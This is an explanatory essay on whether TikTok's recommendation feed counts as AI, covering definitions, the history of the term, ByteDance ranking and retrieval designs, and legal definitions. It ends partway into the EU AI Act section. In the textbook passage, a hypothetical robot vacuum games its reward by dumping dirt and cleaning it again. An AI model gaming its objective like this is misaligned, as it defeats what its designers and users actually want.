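# Whether Recommendation Algorithms Such as TikTok's Are AI, and Why "AI" Does Not Mean Only Large Language Models

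## The question and the terms it needs

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items, such as videos or posts, for a particular user. A feed is the stream of items that the user sees. TikTok's For You page is a feed, and YouTube, Instagram and X have feeds too. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and usually trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on LLMs. Engineers build both recommender systems and LLMs with machine learning, and researchers classify both as artificial intelligence (AI). In everyday speech, though, the same person may call ChatGPT "AI" and TikTok's feed "the algorithm".

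Companies and newspapers often talk this way too. In January 2026 a new joint venture under majority American ownership took charge of TikTok's US user data and the software behind its US feed. Its press release, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, said the venture would "retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm" on data from American users. The release uses "AI" only once, in the biography of a director who handles risks from "emerging AI technologies" at an investment fund. Fortune (2026), reporting the deal, called TikTok's algorithm a "content recommendation formula". But engineers retrain machine-learning models, not formulas in the ordinary sense, and they use the same verb for language models.

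People use different names for the same software. A passage on MediaWell, a Social Science Research Council site, contains three within a few lines. The writer says that many people attribute TikTok's success to "advanced AI" and that some users think of "the algorithm" as a divine force, but concludes that TikTok runs "a standard recommender system" like those of its competitors.

### From algorithms to language models

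An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. Long division is one, and so is a method for sorting a list of names. Every computer program, including a chatbot, carries out algorithms, so calling TikTok's feed an algorithm does not distinguish it from ChatGPT.

A programmer can write a rule out in full, such as "show the newest posts first." In machine learning, the programmer writes only the general shape of the calculation and leaves some of its numbers, called parameters, open. A training procedure then sets the parameters by fitting the calculation to data.

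A toy example, far simpler than anything in commercial use, shows how this works. Suppose a program has to estimate the probability *p* that a viewer will watch a cooking video to the end. It has two inputs: *a*, the share of earlier cooking videos that this viewer finished, and *b*, the length of the new video in minutes. At some point in training the calculation might be

*p* = σ(−1 + 3*a* − 0.5*b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

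The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and the parameters are −1, 3 and −0.5. For a one-minute video and a viewer who finished 80% of earlier cooking videos, the sum in the brackets is 0.9 and *p* is about 0.71. Suppose the viewer swipes the video away. The training procedure compares 0.71 with the true outcome, 0, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With the usual update rule and a step size of 0.1, the parameters become about −1.07, 2.94 and −0.57, and the estimate for the same viewer and video drops to 0.67. After many millions of such corrections, the parameters have values that no programmer chose.

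A neural network consists of many small calculations of this sort, arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs used as inputs to the next. Large networks have billions of parameters. Much of their input consists of embeddings, lists of learned numbers that represent a user, a video or a word inside the model.

In a recommender system, the ranking model scores candidate items by predicting what the user will do with each. It may estimate the chances that the user will finish a video, like it or share it. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement. In a language model, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Both models are trained by making predictions, comparing them with a record, such as a user's swipe or like or the next word of a document, and adjusting the parameters.

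Language models are one kind of neural network, neural networks are one family of machine-learning methods, and machine learning is one branch of AI. AI programs are a small part of all the algorithms that computers run.

The term "recommender system" names a job rather than a method, so it does not fit neatly into this series. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the job as "matching users with items". A page that shows each user the latest posts from the accounts they follow does that job without any learning, so it is too broad to say that recommender systems are AI. Reading material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) defines a recommender system as "a type of artificial intelligence, commonly associated with machine learning", which fits TikTok's feed but not the plain list of latest posts. Recommenders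 built by machine learning are AI. Most are not language models, although some recent systems use a language model to make the recommendations.

Predictive AI, such as a ranking model, estimates an outcome or a behaviour, while generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces new text, images or other content. These terms distinguish systems by their purpose more than by their underlying computation, since a chatbot also works by prediction, one token at a time.

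### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether TikTok's feed is AI may be asking about technology, about law or about language, and the answers need not agree.

The technological question is whether the feed's software has the features by which researchers and standards bodies define AI. This is mostly a question of fact, but the definitions are loose. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report from Stanford University's study of the field, says that AI has no precise, universally accepted definition, and that this has probably helped the field to grow. It recommends a definition by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, for whom intelligence is what lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Software that predicts what a viewer will watch meets that definition fairly easily. But the report also places the pocket calculator and the thermostat at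 the low end of its spectrum of intelligence, so meeting the definition does not prove very much, and stricter definitions make a better test.

Whether a feed legally counts as AI has to be decided one statute at a time, because legislators define terms for the purposes of a particular act, and two acts may classify the same feed differently. A law can also regulate feeds closely without using the word "AI". Engineers may regard a feed as AI, but that does not settle which legal obligations its owner has. If a company is not covered by a statute about AI, that does not show that its software is not AI.

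The label "AI" can be correct and still mislead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this complaint in their book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage reprinted in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024). They imagine a world whose only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Kapoor told Princeton Engineering in an interview that the technologies called AI "often have nothing to do with each other". That is plainly true of some pairs, but less true of a feed and a chatbot, which both rely on trained neural networks.

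*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether the choice of word changes what people think. In the first, 397 participants each rated the thing named by one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and "robot". Participants rated "algorithm" as more familiar and less competent than "artificial intelligence". They were also more inclined to see human traits in "artificial intelligence" than in most of the other terms.

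In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris to check a part of a factory machine; in the other, it assessed his phone calls with customers. Within each version, only the system's name varied, except that a comparison group read about a human manager instead. Overall, participants judged the decision fairer and trusted it more when the system was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence".

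If that result carries over to feeds, calling them "the algorithm" makes them seem more ordinary and more trustworthy than calling them "AI" would. It may not carry over, because the participants, most of them British, judged decisions about employees rather than entertainment, and did so before ChatGPT existed. The name also made no difference on a longer, seven-item scale of procedural justice, or to how participants in the first experiment compared machines with humans on thirteen tasks. The task most like a feed was making shopping recommendations, where participants rated machines and people about equally. Langer and colleagues suspect that an explicit comparison with humans leads people to lump all the terms together as "not a human". The experiments do show that changing the name alone can shift trust in some settings.

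### A short history of the word

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from a funding proposal of 31 August 1955. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the study on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, an encyclopedia history of the meeting, John McCarthy chose the name partly because he did not want to accept the mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, as a guru or have to argue with him.

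The proposal already used "artificial intelligence" to cover more than machines that converse. McCarthy and colleagues listed seven topics, and programming a computer to use language was only one of them. Another was "neuron nets", the forerunners of the networks that now run both chatbots and feeds. The proposal reported partial results on these and called for more theory. The list also included self-improvement, abstraction and the efficiency of calculation.

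For the next three decades, much of the field worked with symbols and explicit rules. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and suggest antibiotics. Such programs did not learn from data, but researchers still called them AI. Researchers have therefore treated learning from data as enough to make a program AI, but never as a requirement.

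Expert systems performed worse than enthusiasts expected. In 1984 the AI researcher Roger Schank and others warned businesses that disappointment would follow, and it did. Funding shrank in what the field calls an AI winter, and some researchers stopped using the term "AI" for their own work. Machine learning became central to the field over the following decades, and recommender systems developed in the same period. Early ones matched items by features, so someone who had bought one detective novel would see another. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar records have chosen, took off in the late 1990s, according to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), which discusses recommenders and generative models together under the heading of artificial intelligence.

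Another explanation for the missing label is the "AI effect": people stop counting a technique as AI once they get used to it. AI100 calls this the field's "perennial fate". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the victory to brute-force calculation. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, had formulated the idea in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but the *CV* page of his website gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Tesler's version concerns human pride, since people who define humanity by its intelligence must deny intelligence to any machine or animal that matches them. The misquotation is the version relevant to feeds because it concerns the name of a technology.

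The AI effect only partly fits the case of feeds. Recommendation had been familiar on shopping sites for about twenty years when ChatGPT arrived, long enough for the novelty to wear off. But ChatGPT has been in everyday use for four years, and people still call it AI, though some deny that it is intelligent, as Tesler would have predicted. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) recounts a dinner with an entrepreneur who was impressed by the new language models but declared them clearly not intelligent. So familiarity alone does not stop people from calling a product AI. What companies and the press call it probably matters too, and they have often called feeds "the algorithm".

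According to the same post, conventional usage decides what words mean and nobody can fix a meaning by decree, which weakens any appeal to history. If enough people use "AI" only for chatbots, that becomes one of its meanings, whatever McCarthy and his colleagues intended.

ChatGPT's launch greatly shifted press attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a study of news articles from before and after the launch, found that some outlets had barely covered AI until then.

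In that 2024 study, only about 1% of Fox News's articles and 3.5% of MSN's came from the six months before the launch, although Forbes and several others had covered the subject steadily. After the launch, 50% to 75% of the articles at most outlets mentioned ChatGPT. The Daily Mirror, at 35%, and BuzzFeed, at 16%, were among the few exceptions. More than a hundred articles mentioned ChatGPT without mentioning AI. These word counts show which product readers saw alongside the term "AI", but not what they thought the term meant.

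Narayanan told VentureBeat that his early talks on "AI snake oil" dealt almost entirely with predictive AI, the kind that scores job applicants or borrowers. By the time he and Kapoor were finishing their book, they had widened it to cover the excitement over generative AI. Damon Beres of The Atlantic, in a newsletter passage quoted by Big Medium, wrote that people now often conflate AI with generative AI because ChatGPT has captured the world's imagination. He thought the most widespread and influential AI programs were still the "less flashy ones quietly whirring away in your pocket", such as the endless feed that TikTok perfected and its competitors copied.

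## How TikTok's feed chooses videos

TikTok plays one video at a time, and its software chooses each one from a pool too large for it to score every video. In its published description, TikTok says the system is "made up of different machine learning models" and lists five steps: selecting candidate videos, predicting how the user will react to each, ranking them, checking whether neighbouring videos are too alike, and applying rules.

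The account leaves out how the models work, how large they are and how the company trains them. The best sources on those points are research papers by engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok and runs Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China. The papers cover Douyin or a product that ByteDance offers to other businesses, and none reports results for TikTok. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, where they give "Douyin / TikTok" as an example of their model's task, but they tested and deployed the model on Douyin. The idea that TikTok's feed uses the same designs is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the same company developed both apps and TikTok's list of predictions includes those that the Douyin models make, such as whether a user will finish or skip a video. TikTok's American feed has been under separate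 ownership since January 2026 and may now differ more from Douyin's.

### Retrieving candidates

A new upload first goes through moderation, which combines automated systems with human reviewers. TikTok removes videos that break its rules and keeps others out of the For You feed because it considers them unsuitable for a broad audience. The software then retrieves a large number of candidates for each user from the remaining videos.

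Douyin has publicly said that it retrieves videos with a "two-tower" model, according to TechNode (2025). The model has two neural networks, or towers. One turns data about a user into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for a video. The software then calculates the dot product of the two embeddings by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For a user with the embedding (1, 0) and a video with the embedding (0.5, 0.5), the dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. A higher dot product means a better match. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and a single entry may not correspond to any topic a person could name.

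Using two separate towers makes the system faster. A video's embedding does not depend on who is watching, so the software can compute it in advance. When a user opens the app, the software only has to compute the user's embedding and find the videos whose embeddings match it best.

Retrieval also draws on other people's behaviour. In TikTok's example, if you and another user have engaged with two of the same videos, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that the other user engaged with. This is collaborative filtering again, but with embeddings, nobody has to program the comparison between the two users. If they react to the same videos, training pushes their embeddings in the same direction.

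Retrieval still leaves too many candidates for the largest model. *SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages on Douyin as recall (another word for retrieval), coarse ranking, filtering and fine ranking. Each stage leaves fewer videos for the next. YouTube and X also work in stages. The final ranker gets only a fraction of the time available for answering a request, because the earlier stages use much of it.

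### Embedding tables

A recommender stores many of its embeddings in tables, with one row for each user, video or other item. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system for storing these tables and keeping them up to date. The system is an older design, and the product the paper names as using it is BytePlus Recommend, a service for business customers.

Large recommenders are difficult to store because they need so many rows. A language model needs rows only for a limited set of word pieces, while a large recommender has orders of magnitude more users and items, and new ones arrive all the time. A common way to save memory is hashing, which uses a fixed formula to convert each ID into a row number within a limited range. Two IDs can then land on the same row, which engineers call a collision. If a skateboarder and a gardener share a row, any correction that improves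 predictions for one may worsen them for the other.

Monolith uses cuckoo hashing to avoid collisions, a method named after the bird that pushes other birds' eggs out of the nest. It keeps two tables, each with its own hashing formula. A new ID goes into its assigned place in the first table. If another ID is already there, the new ID replaces it, and the old one moves to its assigned place in the second table, where it may displace a third. This continues until every ID has its own place. If the displacements form a loop, the software reassigns the places using new formulas. Looking up an ID stays fast because it can only be in one of two places.

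Giving every ID a row would soon exhaust the memory. Popular IDs may occur millions of times in the data, while unpopular ones may occur fewer than ten times, which is too few to train a useful embedding. Monolith therefore gives an ID a row only after it has occurred often enough, and deletes IDs that have been inactive for a set period. A video that almost nobody has watched may have no row, so the model has to use other information, such as who created it.

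Liu and colleagues tested the design on MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings. They trained the same model with and without collisions and compared the two versions by AUC (area under the curve), the usual measure for ranking models. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the user took the action being predicted, such as finishing a video, than to a randomly chosen case where the user did not. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. The version without collisions had the higher AUC throughout training, although the collision rate in the other version was only 7.7% for users and 2.9% for films. A recommendation model in live service, with about a thousand embedding tables, also did better without collisions.

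### Predicting finishes and skips

The final ranker makes the predictions that decide the order of the videos. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that ByteDance deployed for all of Douyin's feed traffic.

The model takes more than 300 features as input. Some describe the user, such as the user's ID, and some describe the candidate video, such as its ID and its author's ID. Others summarise the user's viewing history or combine information about the user and the candidate. The number of this author's videos that the user has finished would be an example of a combined feature. The training data contained billions of user IDs and hundreds of millions of video IDs. Douyin generates trillions of records a day, and the experiments used two weeks of them.

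Each record has labels for what the user did. The finish label is 1 if the user watched the video to the end and 0 otherwise. The skip label is 1 if the user moved on to the next video within a short time. A person who watches half of a long video neither finishes nor skips it, so the model estimates the two probabilities separately. A small, plain neural network that Zhu and colleagues used as a baseline had an AUC of about 86% for finishes and 81% for skips. The largest RankMixer model improved these figures by 0.95% and 1.25%. The engineers count a change of even 0.01 percentage points as significant because they measure it on so much data.

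RankMixer first groups the features by meaning and packs them into 32 vectors of 1,536 numbers each. The engineers call these vectors tokens, although they contain no text. The model then has to combine information across tokens, because whether somebody will finish a video depends on the person and the video together. It cuts every token into 32 equal pieces, then joins the first pieces of all the tokens into one new token, the second pieces into another, and so on. Each new token then passes through its own small neural network. The model performs both steps twice, averages the resulting tokens, and computes its predictions from that average.

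Language models combine tokens differently, by self-attention, which compares every pair of tokens by a dot product and lets the closest matches influence each other most. Zhu and colleagues found this suboptimal for recommendation. They argue that a dot product between any two words is meaningful because all words have embeddings in the same space. A user's ID and a video's attributes come from different spaces, some with hundreds of millions of elements, so a model can hardly learn a sensible measure of similarity between them.

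Using self-attention in a 100-million-parameter version of RankMixer lowered its AUC by only 0.03% but increased computation by 72%. Self-attention was therefore almost as accurate, and the main case against it was the extra computation, which is a more modest conclusion than the paper's argument suggests.

The amount of computation matters because the ranker has to respond in milliseconds. RankMixer has 1.1 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the 16-million-parameter model it replaced, yet its response time went from 14.5 to 14.3 milliseconds. The new design needs 3.6 times fewer operations per parameter and uses about ten times as much of the processors' capacity, and lower numerical precision doubles the processors' top speed. Together, these changes offset the 70-fold growth, since 3.6 × 10 × 2 = 72. The 1.1 billion parameters do not include the embedding tables, which are much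 larger. According to Liu and colleagues, ByteDance's production models take up several terabytes, most of it embeddings.

ByteDance measured RankMixer's effect on users with an A/B test, giving some people the old model and others the new one. After eight months, Douyin users with RankMixer were active on 0.29% more days and spent 1.08% more time in the app. They also finished 2.0% more videos and gave 2.4% more likes. The least active users had larger gains of 1.7% in active days and 3.6% in time. Because the test compared two learned rankers, it does not show how much less people would use Douyin without learned ranking.

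### Longer histories and larger rankers

Later ByteDance papers describe rankers that use more of each user's history. Earlier rankers relied on a separate search of a long history to pick out a few old videos that resembled the candidate, and they could not use any that the search missed. In 2025, Guan and colleagues removed that search and let the ranker process up to 10,000 past interactions directly.

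Their model uses a form of attention that compares the candidate with every item in the history and gives more weight to the items that match. For a candidate about baking bread, the user's reactions to earlier baking videos would count for more than their reactions to football clips. The model needs less computation than full self-attention because it doesn't compare the old videos with one another. When the history grows from 500 items to 10,000, the computation grows about 20-fold, rather than the roughly 114-fold of full self-attention. The engineers also save money by training on histories that average about 2,000 items, although the model handles 10,000 in use.

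In a month-long test on Douyin, the longer histories increased time in the app by 0.93% and the number of videos finished by 3.3%. The average number of content categories per user also rose by 1.6%, so by this rough measure, matching videos more closely to people's past behavior did not narrow what they watched. ByteDance estimated that the change raised its serving costs by about 17%, which it considered acceptable.

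By September 2026 the limit on Douyin had risen to 100,000 interactions, which a user can accumulate in a single year. In *SequenceO1*, Guan and colleagues describe how one part of the model compresses the whole history into a summary of roughly a thousand vectors. The summary does not depend on the candidate video, so the software can store it for up to an hour and reuse it for every candidate. The latest 10,000 interactions still go into the ranker individually. Compared with the earlier system, time in the app rose by 1.5% and finished videos by 2.3%, while dislikes fell by 7%.

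The ranking models have also grown. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the RankMixer design to 7 billion parameters in live use and 15 billion in offline experiments. Both models rank advertisements on Douyin. A 4-billion-parameter version handles shopping, where it increased orders by 1.7%, and a 2-billion-parameter version handles live streams, where it increased payments by 1.4%. These results do not cover the ranking of ordinary videos, for which the billion-parameter RankMixer remains the best-documented model.

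Douyin's public explanations are simpler than its engineers' papers. The company said publicly in 2025 that it ranks with a "Wide&Deep" model, which combines a one-layer and a many-layer network. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*, a Chinese news report on Douyin's later interactive demonstration, names the same model. But the papers describe a different architecture, RankMixer, running at full traffic. The public version is probably a teaching example, and treating either app's explanatory pages as a full specification would be unwise.

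### Combining the predictions

TikTok says it predicts how likely a viewer is to take various actions on a video, including liking, sharing, commenting, finishing, skipping, following the author, tapping the soundtrack, marking the video "Not Interested" and watching for a certain amount of time. These predictions alone do not determine an order, because a viewer may be more likely to finish one video but more likely to share another. TikTok says it combines the predictions into one overall score per video.

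A leaked document gives some idea of the formula. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, a New York Times column from December 2021, described an internal guide for employees with the heading "TikTok Algo 101". A company spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic and said that it explained the algorithm to non-technical staff, according to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. Gizmodo reproduced the equation:

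score = P<sub>like</sub> × V<sub>like</sub> + P<sub>comment</sub> × V<sub>comment</sub> + E<sub>playtime</sub> × V<sub>playtime</sub> + P<sub>play</sub> × V<sub>play</sub>

The newspaper did not define the symbols. P most likely stands for the predicted probabilities, E for the estimated playing time, and V for the value the company places on each action. The document calls the equation "highly simplified", and it is now at least five years old.

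An example with invented numbers shows what such a formula does. Suppose that a finish is worth 1 point, a like 5 and a share 10, and that a skip costs 1 point. The ranker has made these predictions for two videos:

| | Finish | Like | Share | Skip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 5 | 10 | −1 | |
| Video A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Video B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.90 |

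Video A scores 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.2 = 0.75, and video B scores 0.4 + 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.3 = 0.90. B comes first because its higher chances of a like and a share outweigh its lower chance of being finished and higher chance of being skipped.

The result depends on the weights. If a share were worth only 2 points, A would score 0.67 and B 0.66, so A would come first for the same user and videos. The two videos tie when a share is worth 2.5 points. Machine learning supplies the probabilities in the table, but the weights reflect what the company wants from the feed. According to Smith, the leaked guide listed four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value".

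TikTok does not publish its current weights. In 2020, when it first explained the For You page in any detail, it described some actions as stronger signals than others. Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about "the algorithm"* (2020) lists watching a video from beginning to end and sharing it among the strong signals.

### Checks, rules and display

Before showing the highest-scoring videos, TikTok compares them with one another. If some are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound, it replaces them with others. This step is necessary because the ranker scores each video separately. Someone who loves one dance trend might have ten versions of it at the top of the list and still find ten in a row tedious.

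Other rules apply at various stages. One ensures that the feed includes videos by creators in the user's region. Another excludes all posts by users under 16. People wrote these rules, and training does not change them. Users can add some of their own by entering words or hashtags to exclude from the feed. TikTok's recommender thus combines predictions from learned models with handwritten rules that limit how those predictions can shape the feed.

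Douyin also adds some randomness to its recommendations. The demonstration that Huanqiu describes has a slider for random disturbance, which changes the list of recommendations from uniform to varied as the visitor moves it. Randomness is useful because a feed that only showed people the kinds of video they had already watched would collect no data on whether they might like something else. Another control in the demonstration, an "interest clock", adjusts the recommendations to the time of day.

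### From a swipe to a training example

When a user watches a video, likes it or swipes it away, the app records the reaction. To train on this record, the system must match it with the features that the ranker used to make its prediction. In Monolith, the features and the user's actions arrive in two separate streams and may arrive out of order. A program called a joiner pairs them using a unique key for each request. Some reactions come late, as when a shopper takes several days to decide on a purchase. The joiner therefore moves features that have waited a long time from memory to disk and looks for them there when the action arrives.

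For most actions, the pairs include many more cases of people not doing something than of people doing it. Monolith discards some of these negative examples so that they don't outnumber the positive ones so heavily. Without a correction, this would make the predictions too high. If 1% of viewers share a video and the system keeps only a tenth of the non-sharers, the share rate in the training data rises to about 9%. The software applies the correction when it makes live predictions.

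Each example then adjusts the model. Take the user with the embedding (1, 0) and the video with the embedding (0.5, 0.5) again, and suppose that the model predicts the chance of a finish by putting their dot product through the function σ from the cooking example. The dot product is 0.5, so the prediction is σ(0.5) = 0.622. The user finishes the video, which makes the true outcome 1 and the error 1 − 0.622 = 0.378. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule for updating the user's embedding is

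new embedding = (1, 0) + 0.5 × 0.378 × (0.5, 0.5) ≈ (1.094, 0.094).

The user's embedding has moved slightly towards the video's, which raises the dot product to 0.594 and the prediction for that video to 0.644. Predictions for videos with similar embeddings rise too. A skip would have moved the user's embedding the other way. The ranker that Guan and colleagues built for Douyin is much larger, but it also ends in the function σ, and it is trained with the error measure from which this rule follows.

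For simplicity, the example changes only the user's embedding. In practice the video's embedding changes too, so one viewer's reaction affects what other people see. By the same rule, the video's embedding would become about (0.689, 0.5). For a second user whose embedding is also (1, 0), the predicted chance of finishing the video would then rise from 0.622 to 0.666, even though that user has done nothing.

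### Updates by the minute

Many machine-learning systems learn in batches, meaning engineers train a model on stored data, put it into service and replace it later. Monolith also starts with batch training, but then switches to online training, in which new user behaviour keeps updating the model while it is in service. Liu and colleagues justify this by how quickly interests change. They write that visual and linguistic patterns barely develop over centuries, whereas a user's enthusiasm can shift from one minute to the next.

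Monolith keeps one copy of the parameters for training and another for serving users. Copying several terabytes from one to the other every minute would be impractical, so the system sends only the embeddings that have changed since the last update. If 100,000 IDs change in a minute and each embedding has 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes. The system sends the neural network's parameters, which change more slowly, once a day when traffic is low.

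Liu and colleagues used seven days of public ad-click data from the company Criteo to test how much the speed of updates matters. They trained a model on the first five days, then compared a version that stayed fixed with one that kept training during the last two days and passed on its new parameters at fixed intervals. The fixed version reached an average AUC of 79.43%. The other reached 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with updates every hour, and 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes. Most of the gain came from continuing to train at all, since going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 percentage points.

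A live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models showed a much bigger difference. Online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. The paper gives neither the AUC values nor the age of the batch-trained model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from faster updates and how much from comparison with an outdated model. After this test, the engineers chose to update embeddings about once a minute. Both experiments involved ad clicks, and the results may not apply equally to entertainment videos.

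### How quickly TikTok's feed responds

If TikTok updates its models as Monolith does, we might expect a like to change the next few videos. Many users believe that it does. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief using TikTok viewing histories that 100 people had downloaded and donated. The researchers used a vision-language model, which processes images and sound together with text, to turn about 2.65 million of the videos into vectors so that they could measure how similar any two videos were.

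They then compared the videos that came just before and just after each of about 83,000 likes. The ten videos before a like resembled the liked video more than the ten after it did, the opposite of what would be expected if a like drew similar videos into the feed. With a hundred videos on each side, the difference was weaker but in the same direction. Shares showed the same pattern.

This does not prove that TikTok ignores likes. People may tend to press the like button after a run of similar videos, and such a run would eventually end even without the like. The histories cannot show what the feed would have contained otherwise. The effect of a like may also be delayed. In a related experiment in a web browser, TikTok loaded 5 to 11 videos at a time, so it may already have chosen the next few when the user reacted. A fast update can also be small. In the worked example, a finished video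 raised the prediction by only 0.022.

The feed changes a lot over longer periods. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 groups by content. On a typical day, a user spent about half of their viewing time on five of these groups, but about four of those five were different the next day.

Experiments with accounts that researchers control give better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers decide what each account does. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, developed a way to run such experiments in TikTok's mobile app. They tested explicit signals, such as marking a video "Not Interested", and implicit ones, such as the time spent watching a video. Both changed how much personalised content an account received. "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove an unwanted topic, but the topic came to dominate many feeds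 again when the accounts stopped signalling a lack of interest.

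## Definitions of AI and which recommenders meet them

*Artificial Intelligence*, a standard university textbook by Russell and Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that receive information from their environment and act on it. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that one can regard as sensing its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot may sense with cameras and act with motors, while a program may take in keystrokes, files and network data and act by displaying something on a screen. A rational agent chooses the action expected to score highest on some performance measure, given whatever inputs it has received so far and the knowledge its designers built in.

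TikTok's feed fits this description well. Its inputs include swipes, likes and watch times, its actions are the videos it plays, and its performance measure is the weighted engagement in its scoring formula. The randomness that Douyin mixes into its recommendations also fits, because Russell and Norvig count gathering information as part of rational behaviour.

A rational agent in this sense doesn't have to be useful. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up can score highly by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. As Russell and Norvig put it, "what you ask for is what you get". A feed can likewise be a rational agent whether or not the engagement it produces benefits viewers.

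One of the chapter's examples is a program, close to a modern feed, that scans internet news sources, shows users the items likely to interest them and sells advertising space. Russell and Norvig note that it would have to learn what interests each user and each advertiser.

The definition is less helpful for very simple programs. One could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" when it receives "2 + 2 =", but Russell and Norvig admit that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They use the idea of an agent as a tool for analysis, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In their view, AI deals with systems that have substantial computing resources and tasks that require "nontrivial decision making". They also consider an agent less autonomous the more it relies on its designers' knowledge instead of its own inputs.

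### Three official definitions

Legislators need firmer wording, because a statute has to apply to some systems and not to others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition in May 2019 as part of its AI Principles. The US Congress used nearly the same words in a law of January 2021, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022) as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). OECD members approved a revised version in November 2023, and the EU took over most of it in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. All four texts define AI, or an AI system, as "a machine-based system". They continue as follows:

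| | OECD 2019 | US, 2021 | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Same | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same |
| Process | Can "make" the outputs | Same, and a second sentence requires models | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same |
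| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | Same | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

Every version includes "recommendations", which was there before ChatGPT existed and several years before "content" was added in 2023. The OECD explains that it added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a subset of the other three outputs.

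A program that recommends things still has to meet the other conditions. In the later texts, the main one is that the system "infers" how to generate its output. Under the OECD's explanation, a system does this when it processes its input through "one or more models and underlying algorithms". The American text has a similar condition in its second sentence, under which AI systems use inputs to perceive environments, to "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and to formulate options by applying those models. The same section of the U.S. Code defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence", so under this statute any machine-learning program is AI.

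The EU definition has the most detailed official commentary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first issued guidelines on it in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July 2025. In the February announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised to update them as new questions arose. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

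### TikTok's feed and the seven EU elements

The Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. A system must be machine-based, have some autonomy, have objectives, infer how to generate outputs, produce outputs of the listed kinds, and be able to influence an environment, and it may also adapt after deployment. TikTok's feed runs on computers, so it meets the first element.

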